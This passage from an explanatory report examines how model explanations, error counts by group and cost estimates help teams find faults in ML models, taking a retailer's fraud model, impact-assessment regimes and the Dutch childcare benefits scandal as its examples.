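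In that study the researchers knew which fault they had planted and where it would show. A real team often doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore told some participants about possible misleading signals and left the others uninformed. The signals were a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Two hundred people took part, about half of whom had trained a model before. These are their median ratings, on the same scale, for models that relied on such a signal:

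| Explanation shown | Not told about the signals | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations had some effect, because without them people were inclined to recommend the defective models. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided team may well release the model. Only people who knew about the signals and saw the influence of named concepts rejected the defective models. That method measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has defined beforehand, such as a hospital tag, so it can't reveal a concept nobody has thought of.

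In the accompanying computer tests, attributions often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it, which would send a team after a fault that did not exist. They also did not reliably show the model's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also published in 2022, however, proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect unknown signals, and holds that some may be effective. But a difference that a score can detect may be too subtle for a person to notice.

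Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested whether heatmaps help people choose between two models. Participants with machine-learning experience compared a sound model for detecting buses and trains with one trained on pictures of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as buses and trains. Without heatmaps, they picked the model more likely to be right about an image 68% of the time. None of the heatmaps improved this significantly, including artificial ones designed to reveal the answer. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

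In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) give a reason for the false alarms. They trained models to tell cats from dogs. For some models they put a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, for others on half of each, and for the rest on none. The watermark was a useful clue only in the first case. Yet all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever images the model had learned from. Whether a model was trained on the first or second set of images explained only 2–3% of the variation in that importance. The heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model at all.

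This casts doubt on a well-known success story, in which a heatmap seemed to show that a model recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The model may well have relied on the watermark, but according to Clark and colleagues, a heatmap would have highlighted such a conspicuous mark even if it hadn't. Changing the test images was much more informative. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models with the shortcut scored 0.92 on images with the original pattern and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Models trained on the balanced images scored 0.89 on both. These findings concern images, and it isn't clear how far they apply to a table like the retailer's.

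Many teams would not notice if their explanations were misleading. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Just over half wanted to debug a model, and 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. About a quarter either did not check whether the explanation was faithful to the model or assumed that it was.

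Newer methods look for patterns across many explanations and put them into words. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the sounds that best explained a model's decisions, had AI models describe them, and had a language model pick out the recurring concepts. For a model meant to recognise applause, one of these concepts was "laughter". A person reading that word can see the problem without having suspected laughter beforehand. The method reliably found shortcuts in data where the researchers controlled whether there was one, but finding an unknown number of them in a hospital's archive is harder.

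Delzer and Bender tested an older method that groups images by their heatmaps. It struggled with complex features. For example, one model for recognising blond hair relied on whether the person was a man or a woman, which does not show up in any one part of a face. Repair methods that used explanations generally worked better than those that did not. Unusual behaviour is not always a fault. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that a model may have learned something clinically valid that it rarely needs, so a doctor often has to look at what the software has found.

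### Counting errors by group

A team can also start from the model's errors and look for the kinds of cases where they are most common. This doesn't require an explanation of the model, and it can find a weakness whatever its cause.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide which groups deserve a warning:

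coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct outputs in the group

Suppose the retailer tries its repaired model on 10,000 past payments and finds 500 errors:

| Group | Payments | Errors | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers, usual address | 6,000 | 180 | 36% | 0.03 |
| New delivery address abroad | 300 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
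| Very large amounts | 200 | 20 | 4% | 0.11 |

Regular customers account for the most errors only because they make most of the payments, and a warning about them would be wrong 97% of the time. The model is wrong half the time for new addresses abroad, and this small group accounts for nearly a third of all errors.

The retailer should also separate the two kinds of error. Suppose 140 of the 150 errors are honest payments the system held and 10 are frauds it let through. If it also held 60 real frauds in this group, 140 of the 200 held payments, or 70%, are honest. Reviewers should know that. Warning them about the 10 missed frauds would be useless because they never see those payments. To catch them, the manager would have to lower the threshold.

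A model's error rate is hard to estimate for small groups. If the model makes 2 errors in 20 cases, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. In the collections of Delzer and Bender, the rarest combinations had two validation images each, so the measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They found that this made choosing between models unreliable. A team that cares about a rare group has to collect more cases of it before it can estimate the error rate reliably.

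Group counts have two other weaknesses. They rely on recorded outcomes, so if the retailer records every chargeback as fraud, the model will be counted as correct when it agrees with a wrong record. They also don't show why the model does badly on a group. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that methods that search for such groups automatically are not designed to show which feature the model is using. Once a count has found such a group, the explanations for its cases are a sensible place to look for the cause.

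### Telling reviewers where the model fails

Repairing a known weakness in a model can take expensive new data and sometimes causes errors elsewhere. In the meantime, a team can warn the people who use the model. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such warnings behaviour descriptions. These report how the model performs on a type of case, without giving reasons, for instance that it wrongly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time. The paper recommends short descriptions that tell people what to do and cover only common or serious failures.

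In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, 225 people sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, or identified satellite images or birds. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw descriptions of two groups of cases in which the AI did badly. The AI was a mock-up that was right on 95% of ordinary cases, and on 40% and 20% of the cases in the two weak groups.

People with descriptions did significantly better than people without AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. They did not do significantly better overall on any task than people who saw the AI's answers alone. The descriptions helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People could tell these birds apart on their own but tended to accept the AI's wrong answer unless a description warned them.

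The descriptions did not significantly help with the groups of hotel reviews where the AI did badly, probably because people could not tell fake reviews from real ones and did not know what to do with the warning. Since there were only two possible answers, people would have been right 80% of the time if they had reversed the AI's answer in the group where it was right 20% of the time. A description for such a task should therefore include an instruction as well as a percentage.

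Stringham and colleagues tested whether people can anticipate a model's errors. Twenty people looked at questions from an exam-style test and said whether they would rely on the language model GPT-3.5 for each. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them improved, and the average gain was large. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. Participants got worse on four of the test's subjects, apparently because they applied a warning to questions it didn't fit. On questions about moral scenarios, the accuracy of their judgements fell from 64% to 12%.

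The warnings also have to be accurate. Stringham and colleagues tried several automatic ways of describing known weaknesses, and the results ranged from close matches to descriptions too inaccurate to be useful. There may also be few error patterns to teach. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which covered 11%. Most of both models' errors were therefore outside any group that would have called for a warning.

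### Choosing methods and recording the results

The methods miss different things, so a team needs more than one of them:

| Method | Can find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of influential inputs, checked by domain experts | Leaks and shortcuts in named inputs with a large influence | Weak leaks, leaks from the way the team divided its data, wrong labels |
| Heatmaps | Visible shortcuts that someone already suspects | Blur and other diffuse signals, wrong labels |
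| Automatic search for recurring patterns | Unsuspected shortcuts that are easy to put into words or rules | Shortcuts that are hard to describe, such as those based on writing style |
| Altering or removing an input | Whether the model really relies on a suspected input | Anything nobody thought to test |
| Error counts by group | Weak groups, whatever the cause | The cause, very small groups, groups missing from the data, errors in the recorded outcomes |

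The retailer can keep a short record of these checks. For new delivery addresses abroad, it would record that 70% of held payments in the trial were honest, and that reviewers must call the customer before refusing one. It would also give the number of payments behind that figure and the date of the trial, so that later readers can judge whether the figure still applies. The team should also list the conditions it could not test. If the retailer is about to start selling in Brazil, its past payments include no Brazilian orders, so nobody knows the error rate there. Staff should decide Brazilian payments without the score until there are enough for a trial.

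## Estimating what the mistakes would cost

Knowing where a model fails doesn't tell a manager which failures are worth fixing, since a fault that causes hundreds of errors may cost less than one that causes ten. The basic estimate multiplies the number of cases by the rate of each error and by the cost of one such error, and adds the results:

expected cost = (genuine cases × false positive rate × cost of a false positive) + (fraudulent cases × false negative rate × cost of a false negative)

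The false positive rate here is the share of genuine cases that the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share of fraudulent cases that it passes. A manager can measure both rates by testing the model on past cases. The costs of these errors are harder to estimate because they depend on what happens afterwards.

### What a missed fraud and a blocked customer cost

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* works out these costs for its online merchant. Its measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions. The researchers express each gain or loss as a multiple of the payment's value:

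- An honest payment that goes through is worth 4 times its value: the payment itself, plus an expected 3 times as much from the customer's later purchases. Customers returned 2.3 times on average within a year, and the researchers wanted to count several years.
- Blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 times the payment. There is a 50% chance that the customer doesn't complete the purchase with another card, which costs 0.5, and a 10% chance that the customer leaves for good, which costs 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.
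- A missed fraud costs 3 times the payment. The merchant loses the goods, returns the money to the cardholder and pays a surcharge to the card processors. Lax checks also attract more fraudsters and can bring penalties. (The paper writes this parameter as −3, but the formula needs its size.)
- A fraud that the merchant stops brings neither gain nor loss.

This gives:

regret = (3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of blocked honest payments) / (4 × value of all honest payments)

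Take 1,000 payments of $200 each, 150 of them fraudulent. A missed fraud costs $600 and a blocked customer $160. The possible revenue is 850 × $800 = $680,000. Here are two models' results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds missed | 76 | 92 |
| Honest customers blocked | 102 | 68 |
| Accuracy | 82.2% | 84.0% |
| Cost of missed frauds | $45,600 | $55,200 |
| Cost of blocked customers | $16,320 | $10,880 |
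| Total lost | $61,920 | $66,080 |
| Regret | 9.1% | 9.7% |

Model B makes 18 fewer errors but costs $4,160 more, because more of its errors are the expensive kind. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. A system that let every payment through would be 85% accurate, better than either model, but would lose $90,000.

The error rates in the table match those of the study's fraud analysts under two conditions. Regret did not differ significantly between those conditions, so the example shows how the arithmetic can reverse a ranking but is not evidence that either condition was better.

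### How much depends on the assumptions

The value of later purchases was the only figure that came mainly from the merchant's data. The researchers could not tell from the data how often a blocked customer pays another way, so they treated the two possibilities as equally likely. They chose the 10% because the merchant was confident of keeping its customers, and they set the cost of a missed fraud after talking to the analysts.

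A manager with equally rough figures can work out the point at which the decision would change. Model A blocks 34 more honest customers than model B but misses 16 fewer frauds, so it is cheaper as long as a missed fraud costs more than about 2.1 times as much as a blocked customer (34 / 16). With the values above, the ratio is 3.75 (3 / 0.8). If a missed fraud cost only as much as the payment itself, the lowest value the researchers tried, the ratio would be 1.25 and model B would be cheaper. The manager therefore only needs to know whether the true ratio is above about 2.1.

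The amounts matter too. If the frauds that model A missed averaged $220 instead of $200, its total loss would rise to $66,480, slightly more than model B's. The retailer should therefore add up the actual values of the payments, as the study did, rather than multiply the number of errors by an average.

The difference in cost between the models could also be due to chance. Model A missed 76 of 150 frauds in this test, but it could easily miss 64 or 88 in another set of 150. Twelve frauds at $600 each come to $7,200, which is more than the difference between the models. Before choosing on cost, the retailer would want to run both models on a larger set of the same payments.

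Whether an error rate or regret is acceptable depends on the setting. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) point out in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* that a business may accept a weaker fraud model where fraud costs it less. They also warn that a summary figure can hide critical information, which is a good reason to keep all the rows of the table above, not just the last.

### Harms that money measures badly

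Percent dollar regret counts only the merchant's revenue. If every blocked customer paid with another card and came back as often as before, blocking them would cost nothing in this calculation, however much trouble it caused them. That may be good enough for a shop, but not for a public agency or a hospital, where people outside the organisation suffer most of the harm.

In the lead-inspection example, 700 unnecessary visits at $100 each would cost $70,000. The model also missed 200 homes with a lead hazard, and the harm to a child who lives in one has no comparable price. The manager can still record, next to the financial estimate, how severe each kind of error is, whether anyone can undo it, who bears it, whether it keeps happening to the same people, and how soon someone discovers it.

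Averages tend to hide how severe individual losses are. A hundred customers losing $100 each and one family losing $10,000 make the same total, but the family may be unable to pay its rent. Some losses are also permanent. The retailer can release a held payment the next morning, but an agency that restores a wrongly stopped benefit after three years can't give back the flat the family lost in the meantime.

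The people who choose a threshold often don't bear the consequences of both kinds of error. The retailer pays for most of the missed fraud, while its customers put up with much of the inconvenience of preventing it. In a single total, a saving for the retailer could cancel out a loss for its customers, so the manager should keep the two amounts separate.

Errors that repeatedly affect the same customers are easy to miss because the repetition doesn't change the total number of errors. Suppose 850 honest customers each make ten payments and the system blocks 12% of the payments, or 1,020. If the errors fall at random, about 72% of the customers have at least one payment blocked, and hardly anyone has more than a few. But if the cause is something stable, such as living abroad, the system may block all ten payments from the same 102 customers and none from the rest. The chance that each of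 those 102 leaves is far higher than one in ten, so a cost of 0.8 times the payment would be too low for them.

Delay also adds to the harm. A fault that blocks 20 honest customers a week causes 40 errors if staff find it after two weeks, and 1,040 if they take a year. Staff will never discover some errors unless they look for them. The retailer hears about many missed frauds through chargebacks, but a customer whose payment it refused may shop elsewhere, and the refusal will remain in the records as a prevented fraud.

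The organisation therefore has to check a random sample of the cases it treats as settled, or its estimate will leave out the errors among them. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a model used on employment insurance claims, provides for random manual checks by agents of claims where nobody expects the benefit to change. If agents checked 500 of 50,000 such claims and found 10 errors, they could estimate about 1,000 errors in all.

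### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare allowance fraud. It often demanded a full year's allowance back over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, leaving many families tens of thousands of euros in debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Rajiv cites the scandal and Amnesty International's report on it, *Xenophobic machines*, as a warning about the careless use of algorithms.

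The authority had used a model to select applications for manual review. According to Amnesty, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the officials who reviewed the high-scoring applications did not learn why the scores were high.

An estimate limited to the authority's own money would have been badly wrong, because some of the harm would have counted as income. A family might have received €10,000 and been unable to prove that it had paid €200 of its own share. If the authority reclaimed the full amount, its accounts would show €10,000 recovered, while the family would have a debt that might take years to pay off. Parents bore nearly all of the cost. The authority could also refuse a payment plan to parents it considered deliberate fraudsters. Many parents waited years for anyone to accept that they had done nothing wrong, and later compensation could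 not undo all the effects of those years.

A list of the model's inputs would have shown that it used nationality, and a count of errors by group would have shown whether it wrongly selected parents without Dutch nationality more often. A reviewer who saw the reasons for a score might have asked for a missing document before suspecting fraud. But an explanation of the model could not have revealed the rule that made parents repay the whole allowance over a small discrepancy. Investigators also selected some families without the model, pursuing parents as a group because they used the same childcare agency.

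### What explanations add to the estimate

Explanations can connect a cost to a cause that someone can repair. In the retailer's trial, the repaired model held 140 honest payments to new addresses abroad and missed 10 frauds there, and it made 180 errors on regular customers' payments. Suppose half of those 180 were missed frauds, every payment was worth $200, and reviewers would have refused everything the system held:

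| Group | Payments | Cost of errors | Cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers, usual address | 6,000 | $68,400 | $11 |
| New delivery address abroad | 300 | $28,400 | $95 |

Errors on regular customers' payments account for most of the total cost, although the average cost per payment is much higher in the smaller group. If explanations show that a foreign connection contributed most to the score for 110 of the 140 honest payments held, refusing those 110 payments would cost 110 × $160 = $17,600. The retailer could save at most that much on them by improving how it records or uses connections. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because some of the payments would still score above the threshold. The team can find out how many by scoring the payments again with the input corrected.

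A counterfactual explanation shows how large an error in the data has to be to change an outcome. At the retailer, one wrong entry in the lookup table can raise the score of a payment to a new address from 12.5% to 40%, which is enough to hold it. A payment to the customer's usual address scores only 15% even over a foreign connection, so the same wrong entry would not cause a hold. If the table lists 2% of domestic connections as foreign, the system will wrongly hold about 20 of every 1,000 honest domestic payments to new addresses and none of those to usual addresses. A check of the table's overall accuracy would not reveal that the wrongly held payments all come from customers who have just moved.

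These calculations stop once the payment is held. No explanation of the model can show whether the customer then pays with another card, gives up or never returns, but the 0.5 and the 0.1 in the regret formula depend on which of these happens. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) separates a system's predictive accuracy from its effect on decisions, which researchers can estimate by comparing decisions made with and without the system.

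The retailer could do something similar for its customers by releasing a random selection of borderline payments and following the honest customers for a year. If 45% of those whose payments it released came back, but only 30% of those whose payments it refused, refusal would have driven away 15% of the honest customers it refused. The cost of a blocked customer would then be 0.5 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.95 times the payment. The experiment would let some fraud through, so the retailer would need to limit the size of the payments it released.

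### What formal assessments ask about errors

Some organisations have to estimate the effects of their systems in a set form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the algorithmic impact assessment to a 2018 proposal modelled on environmental assessment, in which an organisation describes a system and its purpose before using it. Three current instruments cover errors in rather different ways:

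| | Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, for high-risk systems | Federal departments that automate decisions | Any organisation that chooses to |
| What it covers about errors | Groups affected, specific risks of harm, and the response if harm occurs | Severity, duration and reversibility, and performance for different groups | Failures and foreseeable misuse |
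| Result | A completed form for the supervising authority | A published score and an impact level from I to IV | The organisation's own document |

Article 27, available in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, also applies to firms that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It would not normally apply to a shop's fraud model. An organisation it covers must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system, and how anyone can complain.

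Article 27 does not explicitly require the organisation to address error rates. The organisation must take into account the provider's information about the system, which should include its tested accuracy, but it could describe a "risk of wrongful refusal" without estimating how many wrongful refusals to expect. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) criticises Article 27 for addressing the effect on rights only indirectly, through risks of harm, when a direct assessment is possible.

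The July 2026 amendment, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), lets organisations reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire for the task. The duty will apply from December 2027. Reuse saves work, but an assessment written about personal data may barely cover wrong outputs.

Canada's questions come closer to measuring the consequences of an error. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments have to rate the impact of people being "wrongfully included or overlooked by the system", which covers false positives and false negatives. They also state whether the effects are reversible, how long they could last, which clients would suffer most, and whether the department has a way to log overrides. But departments rate severity without giving the number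 of errors, so one whose system wrongly refuses 1% of applicants could give the same answer as one whose system wrongly refuses 20%.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* turns the answers into a score. Its 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points and its 41 questions about safeguards up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. For example, a system that scores 90 on risk (53%) is at Level III, high impact. If the department earns 62 safeguard points rather than 61, it passes the 80% mark, the risk score falls to 76.5 (45%), and the system drops to Level II, moderate impact. The level determines which safeguards the department must apply.

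The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but it can understate risks. A department that has never found out how its errors affect people will get a lower risk score than one that has found serious effects.

ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 standard from two international standards bodies, is guidance that organisations can't be certified against, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), has a separate heading for the impact of system failures and lets the organisation set its own scales. It is most specific about when to repeat an assessment. The triggers include changes in the data, the system's performance, its users,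 and the places where the organisation operates or expects to operate. The retailer's plan to sell in Brazil would therefore call for a new assessment before sales begin there.

An organisation can add a calculated estimate to any of the three. Without figures, an assessment depends heavily on what its writers can imagine. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024) notes that assessors may overlook or underestimate some impacts because nobody observes or measures them directly. It still values the discussions that assessments start, because they let people disagree with a design before it is fixed.

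### Whether assessments change decisions

There is more evidence that people find such discussions useful than that the discussions change decisions. In 2023 the Dutch interior ministry commissioned trials of the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, a Dutch instrument that predates Article 27. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reports 15 trials in government organisations, covering algorithms that were planned, in development or already in use. According to PrivacyWeb, participants were often positive despite earlier scepticism and liked hearing legal, ethical and technical views together. They also sometimes found the process time-consuming and thought some of the questions were less relevant.

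Utrecht University developed the instrument and helped run the trials, and *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* bases its recommendations on experience facilitating the same 15 assessments. Participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that an organisation went on to change or drop a system. Comparing similar projects with and without an assessment would provide better evidence.

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a clearer example of a changed decision. The city built the model to select welfare applications for further investigation. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, describing an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city found bias in testing, revised the model and then tried it on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system.

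A measurement of how the model treated real applicants changed the city's mind, and no questionnaire completed at the design stage could have supplied it. The city had also left itself free to stop, stating in its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register that it would decide after the pilot whether this way of working was better for the people of Amsterdam. The retailer could go further and write down, before its trial in Brazil, how many honest customers it is prepared to block for each fraud it prevents.

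## Checking a single decision with its explanation

Trials and impact assessments deal with many errors at once, whereas a reviewer must decide whether one held payment is an error. The explanation lists the inputs that raised the score, and the reviewer may have information about those inputs that the model lacks. Amarasinghe and colleagues see this as the way explanations could improve such decisions, because the person acting on a score can override it if it seems to depend on unrelated factors.

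### Four checks

A reviewer can ask four questions, in this order:

1. Are the main inputs correct? The reviewer opens the record behind each one. If the lookup table wrongly lists a domestic connection as foreign, the reviewer corrects the entry and scores the payment again, which brings it down from 40% to 12.5%.
2. Do they bear on this case? A new delivery address is a warning sign because thieves have goods sent to places where the cardholder doesn't live. It means little if the cardholder has just moved there.
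3. Is an important known fact missing? Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, mention a cardholder who reports a trip abroad, which cancels out the suspicion raised by a foreign payment. If the report never reaches the model, the reviewer has to take it into account.
4. Would a small, irrelevant change flip the result? The reviewer changes "St." to "Street" in the address and scores the payment again. If the score drops from 40% to 22%, the model is reacting to spelling, and the data scientists need to hear about it.

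Doing the checks in this order saves work, since nobody needs to ask what a foreign connection means for this customer if the connection was domestic. In the fourth check, how much the score changes matters more than whether the decision flips. A payment that scores 30.2% may fall below the 30% threshold after almost any alteration, which only shows that it was borderline.

A payment can pass all four checks and still be honest, as the 60 honest payments among the 100 look-alikes would. An unsure reviewer can look at what happened in similar cases. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes a display of earlier alerts whose explanations resemble the current one's. If most of those alerts were false alarms, the new one deserves more doubt. Fraud analysts at a major Dutch bank found the display useful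 and easy to use.

### Rerunning the model instead of subtracting

Suppose the help-desk notes show that the customer has just moved house. The new address then means nothing, but it contributed 14 points to her payment's score of 40%. The retailer tells reviewers to refuse a payment if the probability of fraud is above 21%, which is about where refusing and releasing cost the same on the merchant's figures. The reviewer has two obvious ways to discount the address, and they lead to different actions:

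| Method | New score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the address's share (40 − 14) | 26% | Refuse |
| Rerun the model with the address unknown | 20% | Release |

Subtracting the address's 14 points from the score removes too little. Those points include only half of the 12 that appear when a new address and a foreign connection occur together, so the other 6 stay in the score. All 12 should go, because the combination is suspicious only if the address is. Subtracting both inputs' shares would give the right answer, 10%, because the shares sum to the whole rise. The method fails when the reviewer discounts one input and keeps another, which reviewers usually need to do.

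The reviewer also has to choose what to put in place of the address. For an unknown address, the software averages the scores for new and usual addresses. If one payment in five goes to a new address, this gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%. But if half of the payments over *foreign connections* go to new addresses, an average weighted for those payments is 27.5%, and the reviewer would refuse the payment. Here the reviewer knows that the parcel is going to the customer's own home, and setting the address to "usual" gives 15% whatever the proportion of new addresses. Fernández-Loría and colleagues advise developers and domain experts to choose replacement values for each application, since one rule is unlikely to suit them all. The retailer should decide in advance what reviewers enter for a customer who has moved.

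The new score is still an estimate. A thief who has taken over an account may also claim that the customer has moved, so the reviewer should check who reported the move. When the score and the threshold are as close as 20% and 21%, calling the customer on the old phone number is more useful than further calculation.

*Shapley Values*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends pairing the shares with plots of how the output changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at how the output responds to a change in an input. A positive share doesn't guarantee that raising the input raises the output.

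They also tested this on neural networks trained on eight datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment, while simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on data in tables. They suggest running the model repeatedly with changed inputs. A thorough search for a hidden dependence on ten inputs could take about 20,000 runs, but a reviewer with one question about one address needs only one or two runs. Reviewers should therefore be able to change an input on the review screen and see the new score.

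A large share may also have no effect on the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example with three inputs, A, B and C, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = A + B + 10AC + 10BC

The system acts if the score is 1 or more. With inputs A, B and C all present, the score is 22, and the Shapley shares are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. Removing C leaves a score of 2, so the system still acts. The decision changes only if both A and B are removed. A reviewer who disproved C alone, the input with the largest share, would not change the decision.

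### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

All of this assumes that the explanation names inputs the model used. If a reviewer changes a supposedly decisive input and the score stays the same, the model may not have used that input. One such result is not conclusive, because either of two inputs can be enough to keep the score the same, as with A and B above. The reviewer should therefore also change both together.

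Data scientists can test the explanation method more thoroughly before reviewers start to use it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, review the main tests:

| Test | Sign of an unfaithful explanation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove inputs from a case, most important first | The score falls no faster than when the team removes inputs at random | The altered cases may be so unusual that the model behaves oddly |
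| Remove those inputs from all the data and retrain | The new model performs about as well as before | Very expensive, and other inputs may carry the same information |
| Replace the model's learned values with random ones | The explanation hardly changes | An explanation can pass and still be wrong |
| Plant a shortcut and confirm that the model uses it | The shortcut is not near the top of the explanation | Shows only whether the method finds that kind of fault |

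These tests can rank the same explanation methods differently, so Sarpong and Commey recommend using several tests and reporting where they conflict. They also warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it matches what an expert would have pointed to. The model may rely on something outside the area the expert marked, and an explanation that agrees with the expert would then be wrong.

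The philosopher Scott Robbins doubts that anyone can judge whether an after-the-fact explanation is correct. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), he compares this to checking a translation from German without knowing German. The objection is fair for explanations that claim to describe a model's inner workings. But a reviewer usually needs to know something simpler, such as whether the address affected this score, and can test this by changing the address and seeing whether the score changes. Robbins also distinguishes outputs that people can verify from those they can't, such as who is the "best" job candidate. Fraud can mostly be verified, and a call to the cardholder may be enough without any explanation.

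### When two explanations disagree

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanations. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often found disagreements when they compared which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. One had seen two explanations of the same prediction, with a bankruptcy counting towards a loan refusal in the first and against it in the second, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

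The team then compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. One model, a neural network, rated criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these inputs were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on news articles, which had many more inputs. But on images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with the same patches of the picture.

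In a further study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations. Their main reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%). Of the 14 who had met such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness, which means testing the explanation against the model.

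Some apparent conflicts between explanations come only from how the methods were set up or from sampling error. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the inputs in the same way. The next step is to compare how they fill in missing inputs and what they use as a reference, because a payment can look unusual among all payments but ordinary among those to new addresses. The team then runs each method with more samples to see how much of the difference is sampling error. If the explanations still conflict, the reviewer can test the disputed input directly. For the refused loan, the reviewer would run the application again without the bankruptcy and see whether the score improves.

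*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement between explanation methods as a warning that a case needs further checks, but adds that the methods can agree and all be wrong. Staff may also miss the warning. In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018), three methods gave different results for an insurer's sick-leave fraud model, but this did not affect how the fraud team and the data scientists judged the explanations.

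The reasons for a decision can also change between models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining a model with a different random seed changed its most important input in 68% of 77 public datasets. This happens when inputs are correlated and a model can use one in place of another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction and found that 76.8% differed on at least one of the top three inputs. Each explanation may still be faithful to its own model. The retailer should record the model version with the reasons for a refusal, because next month's version may refuse the same payment for other reasons.

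### Several counterfactuals for one decision

Counterfactual explanations of the same decision can also differ, which is harder to notice because the screen often shows only one. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) applied ten counterfactual algorithms to one credit applicant and got widely varying explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that even a single method can return several explanations for the same case.

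Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a card payment that a system flagged because it was made abroad, at a casino, by someone who didn't normally gamble. The system would not have flagged the payment if it had been domestic, or if it had been for something the cardholder usually buys. A reviewer who sees only the explanation about the casino might never ask whether the cardholder is on holiday.

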